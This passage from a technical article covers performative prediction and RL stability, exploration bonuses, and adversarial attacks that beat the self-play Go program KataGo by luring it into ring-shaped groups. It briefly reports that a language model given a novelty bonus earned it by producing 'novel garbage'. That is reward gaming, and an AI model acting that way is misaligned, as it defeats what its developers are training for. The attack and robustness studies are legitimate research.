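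The theorem does not guarantee that the loop settles on a model with low error. If θ is restricted to values between −10 and 10 in the squared-loss example with ε = 1.5, retraining climbs to 10 and stops there. The data then have a mean of 16, and 10 is the closest permitted prediction, so the model is stable. Yet of all the permitted models, it has the largest error on the data it generates, while the stable model at −2 predicts the mean of its data exactly. Farina and Perdomo cite proofs that stable solutions can maximize performative risk in this way.

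The theorem also doesn't show that the most recent model is stable. In the threshold example, θ = 0.5 has a stability gap of 0.25 when developers deploy it alone, because it produces only ones. They have to keep the earlier models and draw among them. A single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, finding it is PPAD-hard if εβ/γ is clearly above 1, and researchers know no efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems.

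*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a game to explain why nearly stable mixtures exist. A designer chooses a mixture, and a critic chooses a rival model that would do better on the mixture's data. If the critic has to choose first, the designer can deploy the rival, and the performance gap between the two is zero. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the order of choice makes no difference, so the designer can also choose first and keep the gap as close to zero as desired.

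This argument fails without convexity. The paper gives an example in which the loss is lower the further the model is from the data, and every possible mixture has a gap of at least 0.25. The losses used to train neural networks are generally not convex in the networks' parameters, so these guarantees do not directly apply.

The same paper gives another method that needs far fewer deployments for small models. For a convex loss, the no-regret method needs on the order of a million deployments to guarantee a gap of 0.001. The new method needs roughly d log(1/gap), where d is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 70 deployments for a model with ten parameters. The method is no use for a model with billions of parameters, because it would need billions of deployments. When εβ/γ is at most 1, developers can also replace the resulting mixture with a single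 model whose parameters are the mixture's average.

### Populations that remember past models

The basic theory assumes that the world has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. But listeners' tastes, for example, depend on years of recommendations, not only on this week's. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proposed a simple model of this effect, which Farina and Perdomo describe in their work on online algorithms:

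$$D_t = (1-c)\,D_{t-1} + c\,D(\theta_t)$$

In each round, a share c of the data responds to the current model, and the rest stays as it was.

Memory slows the squared-loss loop whether it is settling or running away. Suppose that c is 0.1 and developers refit the model to the current data in every round. The distance to the stable model then shrinks by 5 per cent per round when ε = 0.5 and grows by 5 per cent per round when ε = 1.5. Without memory, both changes would be 50 per cent. Consecutive rounds look much alike in both cases, so developers cannot easily tell whether the loop is settling by comparing each round with the last. They need to follow the loop for many rounds and check whether the changes are getting smaller or larger.

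In the threshold example, memory makes the oscillation smaller. With c = 0.1, retraining ends up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53 instead of between 0 and 1.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem extends to data that depend in any way on the whole history of models. In expectation, the average loss of a no-regret learner over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed model on the same data by at most Regret_T/T. But this is a weaker form of stability, because the data may never settle and the fixed model is evaluated on data that other models produced. If developers had deployed that fixed model throughout, the data would have been different.

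### Two ways to see reinforcement learning as performative

Perdomo and colleagues describe RL as a case of performative prediction in which the policy is the model and its trajectories are the data. In this sense every RL agent that collects its own data is performative, even if its environment never changes. Repeated retraining then means collecting a batch of trajectories with the current policy, finding the best policy for that batch offline, and running the new policy to collect the next batch.

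This kind of loop can settle because of missing data. If the agent at the fork always goes left, its batch contains nothing from the room on the right. Unless the learning algorithm makes some assumption about unvisited states, the batch gives the agent no reason to change, even if the room on the right is better.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) applies the idea to the environment instead. Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own transition probabilities and rewards, as when pedestrians and other drivers adapt to an automated car. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment it produces. Ordinary RL is the special case in which the environment is the same for every policy (Chen and Huang, 2025, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*). In that case,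 the stable policies are the optimal ones, and a shift in visits from the right room to the left is not a performative effect.

When the environment does react, stable and optimal policies can differ even if there is only one state. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent takes action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for *a* and 0.5 + 0.2θ for *b* (0.2 is again an illustrative value). If the agent always takes *b*, both actions have a reward of 0.5, so switching would gain nothing and the policy is stable. If it takes *a* a quarter of the time, its average reward is 0.525, the highest possible. That policy is not stable, because *b* has a higher reward than *a* in the environment it produces. Retraining would therefore drop *a*, even though taking *a* occasionally raises the reward for *b*.

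Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the environment reacts smoothly and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty on concentrated visits, which encourages the agent to spread its time evenly. The required penalty can be very large. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of only 0.001, their formula requires a penalty coefficient above about 7,500. If no reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh the rewards. As with the loan applicants, real loops may settle under much milder conditions, but the theorem does not cover those conditions.

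These results also rely on assumptions about which states the agent visits. The learner can observe a changed environment only by running its current policy there, so Mandal and colleagues' result for limited data requires enough overlap between the states that different policies visit. Chen and Huang's algorithm finds the optimal policy instead of a stable one, but they assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. Both assumptions exclude states that the current policy never reaches, which are the ones that matter most for novelty.

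### Local and global stability

Since mixtures remove the need for assumptions in performative prediction, Mandal asked whether they do the same in performative RL. The answer depends on how one weights the states. For a mixture μ of policies, there are two stability gaps:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{local}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,A_{\pi}(s,\pi')\Big]$$

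$$\mathrm{Gap}_{global}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,A_{\pi}(s,\pi')\Big]$$

From here on, γ is the discount factor again. A_π(s,π′) is the average advantage, in state s, of the actions that a rival policy π′ would take over those of the deployed policy π. Both gaps measure this advantage in the environment that π produces. They differ only in that the local gap weights each state by how often π visits it, while the global gap weights it by how often π′ would visit it. By the performance difference lemma, the global gap is how much more reward the best rival would earn than π in that environment.

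Mandal proved that an algorithm can bring the local gap to zero in any environment, even one that reacts abruptly. After each round, the algorithm makes actions with high estimated value more probable, with larger changes in states the agent visits more often. The local gap of an equal mixture of the policies from T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. No such guarantee is possible for the global gap.

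The counterexample is a survival chain, which in one version has ten stages. At each stage, an agent chooses one of two actions. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 ends the run with probability 0.2. In environment B, the safe and risky actions are swapped. An agent that survives all ten stages earns a steady reward from then on, and one that fails earns nothing. Deploying a policy produces whichever environment, A or B, that policy is less likely to survive.

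Any deployed policy has at most a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten stages in at least one of A and B. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every stage survives each stage with probability 0.9 and all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Favouring one action can't improve on this in both A and B, because the product of any policy's two chances of survival is at most 0.9²⁰, so the smaller is at most 0.9¹⁰.

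One rival always takes action 1 and another always takes action 2. In either environment, one of them is certain to survive and the other survives 11 per cent of the time, so their average survival rate is 55 per cent. Whatever mixture the designer deploys, the better rival would therefore survive at least 55 per cent of the time in the environments that the mixture produces, and the mixture falls short of that rival by at least 20 percentage points.

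The local gap can miss this entirely. Suppose the designer deploys an even mixture of two policies that choose between two actions with nearly equal probability, one slightly favoring action 1 and the other favoring action 2 by the same amount. Half of the deployments then produce A and half produce B, so each action is the safe choice half of the time. At every stage, the advantage of action 1 in A cancels its disadvantage in B. The local gap approaches zero as the preferences become smaller.

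The advantages no longer cancel when they are weighted by how often the rival that always takes action 1 reaches each stage. This rival reaches the tenth stage every time in A but only 13 per cent of the time in B, so its gains in A count for much more. An agent would therefore gain a lot by switching to action 1 at all ten stages, even though switching at only one would gain nothing on average.

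Approximate global stability is possible if the environment can change only slightly. Let ε_P be the largest possible difference between the next-state probabilities and a fixed reference, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all next states. Mandal gives an algorithm whose global gap eventually falls to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. When γ is 0.9, this limit is 900ε_P. If rewards are at most 1, the total reward cannot exceed 10, so the guarantee is informative only when ε_P is below about 0.011.

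With several learners, the local and global gaps can differ even when the environment does not react. In a two-player version of the chain with fixed rules, the opponent's choice determines which action is safe. Mandal shows a mixture of joint policies with a local gap of zero but a large global gap. An agent that trains against other learners can therefore appear to have settled even though a very different strategy would do much better.

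### What a settled loop can hide

Local stability is weak evidence about unfamiliar states because it gives them little or no weight. In the fork example, the round 100 policy never pulls the lever in the right room. Its global gap is 9.0, the gain from always going right and pulling the lever, but its local gap is only 0.11. If the agent stopped going right, the local gap would be zero and the global gap would still be 9.0. The policy doesn't change the building or the lever, so the difference between the two gaps comes entirely from where the agent spends its time.

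Once a policy settles, its occupancy distribution is fixed, so developers can say clearly which states are familiar to it. They still cannot infer that it would act well in unfamiliar states, or that it has avoided them for a good reason.

With limited data, an agent can miss a better action even in a familiar state. Mandal describes an environment with many actions, one of which is slightly better than the rest as long as the agent takes it less than half the time. With 1,000 actions and ε_P at 0.1, no algorithm can guarantee an expected global gap below 0.11 from 4,000 runs, because it cannot try every action often enough to tell which is better.

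Training a fresh model on the deployed model's data is therefore not enough to test an RL agent's stability, because the data lack the actions that the agent never took. To estimate the global gap, developers would have to preserve the environment as the deployed policy left it, for example in a saved copy of a simulator, and let a new policy explore it freely. In the fork example, the new policy would have to enter the right room often enough to discover the lever, even though its first visits would earn less than staying on the left.

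## Rewarding an agent for reaching new states

An agent whose first visits to the right room earn less than staying on the left will soon stop going there, unless something makes up the difference. An exploration bonus does this by paying the agent for novelty. In the general form that *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives, the agent trains on the reward

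$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

where eₜ is the environment's reward at step t, iₜ is the bonus and β sets its weight. Every bonus contains a definition of novelty, and therefore a reference distribution. The agent then acts on that definition, which changes the data it collects.

Rewarding an agent for trying new actions can greatly reduce the number of episodes it needs to reach a distant goal. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes a chain of n states with a reward only at the end. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random needs about 2ⁿ episodes to reach the reward, while one that rewards itself for untried actions needs about n. With 20 states, that is about a million episodes compared with about 20.

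### From visit counts to prediction errors

The simplest bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state and β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β on the first visit and β/10 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The reference distribution is everything seen in training, and old visits count as much as recent ones.

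Designers also have to choose whether to count states or state-action pairs. After 2,550 visits, the bonus for the right room is only 0.02β if they count states. But if the agent has never pulled the lever there, the count for that state-action pair is still zero. Practical formulas add a small constant to the count, and with a constant of 0.01 the bonus for the first pull would be 10β.

Plain counts fail in video games because the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts from a density model, which assigns a probability to every screen. If ρ is a screen's probability before the model trains on it and ρ′ is its probability straight afterwards, the pseudo-count is

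$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

The pseudo-count follows from requiring that one more sighting of a state raise its count by exactly one. If a sighting raises the state's probability from 1 per cent to 1.98 per cent, the pseudo-count is 1. If it raises it only to 1.01 per cent, the pseudo-count is 99. Montezuma's Revenge has very few rewards, and most earlier agents had scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

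This method also compares new screens with the whole record, but which screens count as alike depends on the density model. Arjovsky warns that a model that generalizes too widely will give a low bonus to states that differ in ways that matter for reward. The model must also learn more and more slowly, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes. If each new screen instead always moves the model's probabilities 1 per cent of the way towards that screen, the pseudo-count is 99ρ, where ρ is the screen's probability before the update. It can never exceed 99, however often the screen appears, so such a model compares new screens with recent experience rather than the whole record.

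A third kind of bonus grows with the error of a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of such errors. The first, too few similar examples, is the only one related to novelty. The others are a random outcome, a network that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find a good solution.

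Random network distillation (RND) changes what the network has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so random outcomes no longer make the target output unpredictable. For both kinds of prediction error, the reference distribution is the predictor's training data, to the extent that its predictions still reflect that data.

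Random network distillation (RND) averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753. PPO without an exploration bonus scored 2,497, and an otherwise similar agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation scored 400.

### The noisy television

The last agent did badly because it had found an outcome it could never learn to predict. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway cannot predict which room it will be in next. Burda and colleagues found that the agent went back and forth between two rooms. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent never stops watching static.

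*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used a grid in which half the cells show a new random pattern of 200 pixels on every visit. With two curiosity rewards from 1991, the agents' models still had average errors of 7.11 and 2.94 on the other, learnable half after 35,000 steps. Guessing one half for every random pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the first agent's model had apparently learned almost nothing.

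One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself, because it cannot get better at predicting static. This resembles Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which static stops being novel once the observer has learned its distribution. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version of this remedy and still calls the problem open. RND does not fully solve it either, because a screen that keeps showing new pictures keeps producing observations the predictor has not trained on.

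In training logs, a noisy television appears as a group of states whose bonus stays high while their visit counts climb. The environment's reward usually stops rising at the same time.

### Novelty within an episode and over training

All the bonuses so far compare a state with experience from the whole of training. An episodic bonus compares it only with the current episode, so its reference distribution is empty at the start of each episode. In *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018), an early example, the agent could earn the bonus for every location again in each new game.

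Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two on small navigation tasks. In MultiRoom, the agent has to cross several rooms with deadly lava walls, and the number of different maps varies. In Corridors, it has to find the exit among dead ends on a single map. Both bonuses counted visits to map coordinates, and the table shows the average reward:

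| Task | Number of maps | Bonus over all training | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

When the map changes, an agent that visits the top left corner of one map learns nothing about the top left corner of the next, but a bonus over all training treats them as the same place. In Corridors, an episodic bonus gives the same reward for every dead end in every episode, whereas a bonus over all training eventually disappears in the dead ends, which encourages the agent to try somewhere else.

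The choice of features mattered as much as the period over which states were counted. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages, which mean the same thing on every map, instead of coordinates, the agent earned 0.99 on unlimited maps with the bonus over all training and 0.59 with the episodic one. Multiplying the two bonuses gave more robust results than using either alone.

### A reward that shrinks as the agent earns it

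Each visit to a state lowers its bonus, so the agent's objective changes as the agent pursues it. Suppose a trip to the left room has a reward of 1 and a trip to the right room has a reward of 0.9. The agent always picks the room with the higher sum of reward and bonus, with β set to 1. About 22 of its first 100 trips go right, but only about 83 of its first 10,000. It never makes more than 100 trips to the right room, because after 100 the bonus there is no larger than the difference in reward. The right room's share of the data therefore falls from about 22 per cent to less than 1 per cent, even though the building stays the same.

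This is auto-induced distributional shift that the designers want, but it makes learning harder. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus persists in the agent's value estimates after it has run out, which can draw the agent back to states that no longer give one. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that never fades can bias the final policy away from the best one.

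Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, add the visit counts to the agent's input, so the same input always earns the same bonus. This improved several kinds of exploration. But if the counts cover all of training, they only grow, so no complete input occurs twice. A novelty detector for such an agent has to leave the counts out.

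As ordinary states lose their bonus, the states that still carry one tend to be hard to reach or survive. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had earned all the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or walked between laser gates. They suggest that these states stayed rare in its experience because they are dangerous. Engineers should log the bonus and the environment's reward separately, since a fall in the total may mean only that the agent has run out of new states to visit.

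### Old states that look new again

Unlike a visit count, which never falls, a neural network can forget states the agent has already visited. Every episode of the Atari game Jamesbond starts with the same frame, so the bonus for that frame should only fall. In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that RND's bonus for it kept rising. As the agent survived longer, the predictor trained on more other frames between one start and the next. In a small grid world, the starting point's bonus also rose when episodes gradually got longer, but it fell when they had a fixed length of 200 steps.

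In an experiment to test how much harm forgetting does, all of a count-based agent's counts were shrunk slightly at every iteration. The agent reached an average reward of 0.6 in a six-room task without shrinkage, but almost zero when the counts shrank by 0.1 per cent per iteration. At that rate, even a state that the agent visits in every iteration never reaches a count above 1,000.

Bykovets and colleagues assumed that policies and value estimators forget in this way. Hwang and colleagues measured forgetting in the novelty model, a separate network with its own reference distribution. The novelty model can therefore score a state as new while the policy still handles it well. Replaying old data may help. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), an environment model trained from a large replay buffer showed no sign of forgetting an object after it was removed, but clearing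 the buffer made the model's errors much worse.

Engineers can detect this failure by saving some observations from early in training and periodically recomputing their bonuses. If the bonuses rise, the novelty model is forgetting those observations.

### Promising regions that the agent abandons

An agent can also fail to return to a partly explored region because the bonuses it has used up do not come back. Suppose it explores halfway down two corridors and then spends a long time in the first. It has already used up the bonus in the near half of the second corridor, and it gradually forgets how to get there. The far end would still give a bonus, but nothing leads the agent to it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, call this detachment. They argue that letting old bonuses grow back would not solve it, because the same thing could happen again.

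They also describe derailment, in which an agent trying to return to a distant state takes exploratory actions along the way that stop it from getting there. Rare stray steps add up in the same way over a long walk on the mountain ledge.

Their method, Go-Explore, deals with both problems by keeping an archive:

1. Group similar-looking screens into cells, and store the best route found so far to each cell.
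2. Pick a promising cell and return to it without exploring, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with better routes to old ones, and repeat.

The archive records everything seen in training and how to get back to it. In a second phase, Go-Explore trained a policy on the best routes. It then averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the previous best was 11,618, and 6,954 in Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules. In a simulated robot-arm task, an agent with a count-based bonus on the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used.

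Detachment is easy to mistake for finished exploration because the bonus in recent data is close to zero in both cases. The full record distinguishes them because, after detachment, it contains rarely visited states at the edge of the explored area that no recent trajectory has entered.

### Bonuses for language models

Researchers have also applied these ideas to language models, whose answers almost never repeat word for word. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average a model's internal activations over an answer to get a vector h, and pay a bonus of

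$$h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$$

Σ combines the vectors of all the answers to the same question in the current batch. An answer's bonus is high if its vector h points in a direction that few of the other vectors share. If the answers fell into separate categories, the bonus would be roughly one divided by the number of answers in the same category. The reference distribution is only the current batch, so an answer that the model has given many times in earlier batches still counts as new if nothing else in this batch resembles it.

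Their model solved as many problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, within 80 attempts each as a model trained with GRPO, a standard RL algorithm, solved within 256. Its answers to another set of problems were also less probable under the original model. But the measure stopped helping when they used it to pick varied answers from a pool of very random samples, probably because incoherent text also looks novel.

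Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found drawbacks to adding novelty directly to the reward. They used RL with verifiable rewards, which scores a model's own answers with an automatic check, and computed an RND bonus from the model's activations. Giving the bonus for wrong answers made training unstable, because the model could get it by producing "novel garbage". Even when only correct answers received the bonus, the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 45.63 to 45.08 per cent. On general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and instruction following, the bonus pushed performance below that of the original model, a decline that the mathematics reward could not measure.

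Direct bonuses do not always hurt. The first drop is small, and *CDE* (2025) reports consistent accuracy gains in mathematics from a different curiosity bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum avoided the damage by training a separate explorer with the bonus. They kept its shortest acceptable correct answer to each problem, up to 500 answers in total. They then trained a student model on those answers, and afterwards by RL without any bonus. One round of this beat ordinary RL run for four times as many steps.

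The same error can also serve as a penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts it when choosing among a language model's answers, to favor answers close to familiar data, where a reward model's scores are more reliable.

### What the final policy can handle

Exploration widens what an agent has seen, but the final policy may not be able to use that experience. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the RND bonus alone, and four of five runs in their best setting reached 6,700 points at some stage. The agents did not keep scoring well, because the bonus gave them no reason to repeat what had become familiar. The gap between experience and ability is even wider after Go-Explore's first phase, which produces successful sequences of actions but no policy that can cope when an action has an unexpected result.

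Other results show lasting gains. After training on the sequences it had found, Go-Explore's robot arm put an object on the correct shelf in 99 per cent of trials. In MultiRoom with unlimited maps, the episodic agent scored 0.87 on maps it had never seen, because no map repeated. The language-model student kept much of the explorers' variety in reasoning strategies, and by the fourth round it had nearly caught up with them, though it did not keep their variety of wording.

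In the robot and language-model cases, the gains came after further training on what exploration had found, so a large archive or a high count of visited states is weak evidence of how well the final policy performs. Developers can test the policy directly by starting it from states saved throughout exploration and recording how often it succeeds. Lan and colleagues similarly started agents from states in other agents' runs.

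## Testing self-play agents against opponents they did not create

Starting an agent from another agent's states shows how it handles situations that its own play would not have led to. In a two-player game, such situations can arise during ordinary play because the opponent makes half of the moves. In self-play, the agent's own habits determine both players' moves. An opponent with different habits can reach positions that hardly ever came up in training, and one who wants to win can look for them on purpose.

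When a policy π plays an opponent μ, the occupancy distribution depends on both, so we write it as d^(π,μ). Self-play collects its data from d^(π,π). Suppose a Go program never opens in the centre of the board. Its copies never do so either, so it gets no practice at answering a central opening, even though the rules allow one.

### Copies, past versions and leagues

The simplest form of self-play trains an agent against the current version of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version is the best reply to the last one, the agent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. An opponent who plays the next move in this cycle beats the current version.

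Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses the average of all past play as the opponent instead. Suppose the agent starts with rock and keeps its previous move whenever two replies are equally good. In the first 100 rounds, it plays rock 28 times and paper and scissors 36 times each. The best reply to that mixture, always playing scissors, gains an average of only 0.08 per game if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

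Julia Robinson proved that the average converges to an unexploitable strategy, which no opponent can beat in the long run. The proof assumes two players with finitely many strategies, where one player's gain is the other's loss and every reply is an exact best response to the opponent's average play so far. The guarantee covers only the average. In round 100 of the example, the agent plays scissors and would lose to rock every time. To play the average, developers would have to keep the old versions and pick among them at random, as with mixtures of models in performative prediction.

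Go fits the assumptions about the game, but no training method finds exact best responses in it, and developers usually release only the latest network. There was still some reason to hope self-play would work well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) cites an argument that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, meaning that strong players seldom form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

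League training keeps a population of agents and draws opponents from it. The population typically includes old versions of the main agents and some agents whose only task is to beat the main ones. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, trained this way. Leagues need more computing power than simple self-play, and their agents can still lose to strategies that no member of the league uses.

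### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned the game through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones with more search as its win rate rose.

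The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the protected program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and the new adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically gave itself a better than 99 per cent chance of winning for most of the game, and often recognized the danger only one move before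 the capture. The adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

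These win rates put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, which is how far above the game's fair value the best possible opponent against it could score on average. If a win counts as 1 and both sides play each colour equally often, the fair value is 0.5. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is therefore at least about 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. Beating a stronger player therefore does not guarantee beating a weaker one, even at the highest level of skill. People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman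 programs, Leela Zero in 6.1 per cent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 per cent.

### Three defences

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that ring-shaped groups are too rare in self-play for the network to learn to judge them. Self-play covers ordinary fights between groups fairly well, but what the network learns from those fights does not carry over to rings. If rarity were the whole problem, adding rings to the training data should solve it.

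Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included games that start from such positions. They made up 0.08 per cent of games at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except for a few games in which KataGo searched very little. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

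Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo. A retrained adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, 27 per cent at 65,536. Another adversary won 91 per cent at 512 visits with a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture under the rules. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training data, but another ring attack beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

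The researchers also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The final adversary used 26 per cent as much compute as the final KataGo, but still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which started from an early stage of training and used less than 5 per cent as much compute, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

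The third defence changed the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer entirely on its own games, because a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached a professional level but lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits, so convolution is not the cause of the weakness.

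Rarity explains only part of the failure. A small number of examples was enough to stop a known attack, but the networks kept losing to new kinds of ring after training on many others. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, since an agent has little incentive to explore when its opponent reasons the same way. To test this, someone would have to train a comparable Go program by another method, such as a league, and attack it in the same way.

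### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses the new network, says it is significantly stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. Greater strength in ordinary games does not show whether it can handle rings, given how the earlier transformer fared. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still names circular groups as a weakness of Go programs.

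In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Shin won by playing solidly and avoiding fights, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under those conditions, not about its resistance to an attack.

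In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a hopeless beginner, even after giving the program nine handicap stones (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks fit the earlier experiments, but he did not name a current version of KataGo or give any win rates. The 56 per cent result from 2024 is therefore better evidence of KataGo's vulnerability, although it concerns an older network.

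### Legal positions that self-play seldom reaches

Every ring in these games is legal, and KataGo trained under the same rules. On definitions that require a changed environment, the rings can count as out of distribution only if the opponent is part of the environment, since the board and the rules are unchanged. A new opponent does change the transition probabilities, as a slippery floor does for a robot, because the next position KataGo faces depends on the opponent's reply. The rings were also reachable in Weltevrede and colleagues' sense, since two suitable policies could have built them during training.

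Comparing the rings with KataGo's own games is more informative. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself but common when it plays the adversary. This comparison worked well until December 2022, when about one training game in 1,250 began to start from a ring position. Whether a later ring is familiar depends on which rings are treated as the same. To a person, changing the stones inside a ring hardly affects how to defend it, but the networks had to learn many of these variations separately. Counting the rings in the training data would therefore overstate how well prepared KataGo is.

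KataGo's confidence would not have worked as a novelty detector, because it stayed high until just before the loss. Its internal activations may be more useful. Wang and colleagues compared a ring of stones with an almost identical position in which one stone broke the circle, and found that a few channels in a late layer differed sharply. They did not test whether a detector could use this difference during a game.

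### A stable score that hides a collapse

An agent's win rate against a copy of itself is about 50 per cent whether it plays well or badly. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Two agents move around a ten-by-ten grid, painting the tiles they stand on, and can lock a tile so that the other cannot repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents had separate networks and trained against each other with PPO.

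After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5 per cent of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6 per cent, though its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 per cent throughout. Singh calls this competitive overfitting. Each agent had adapted so closely to the other that it could no longer cope with random moves.

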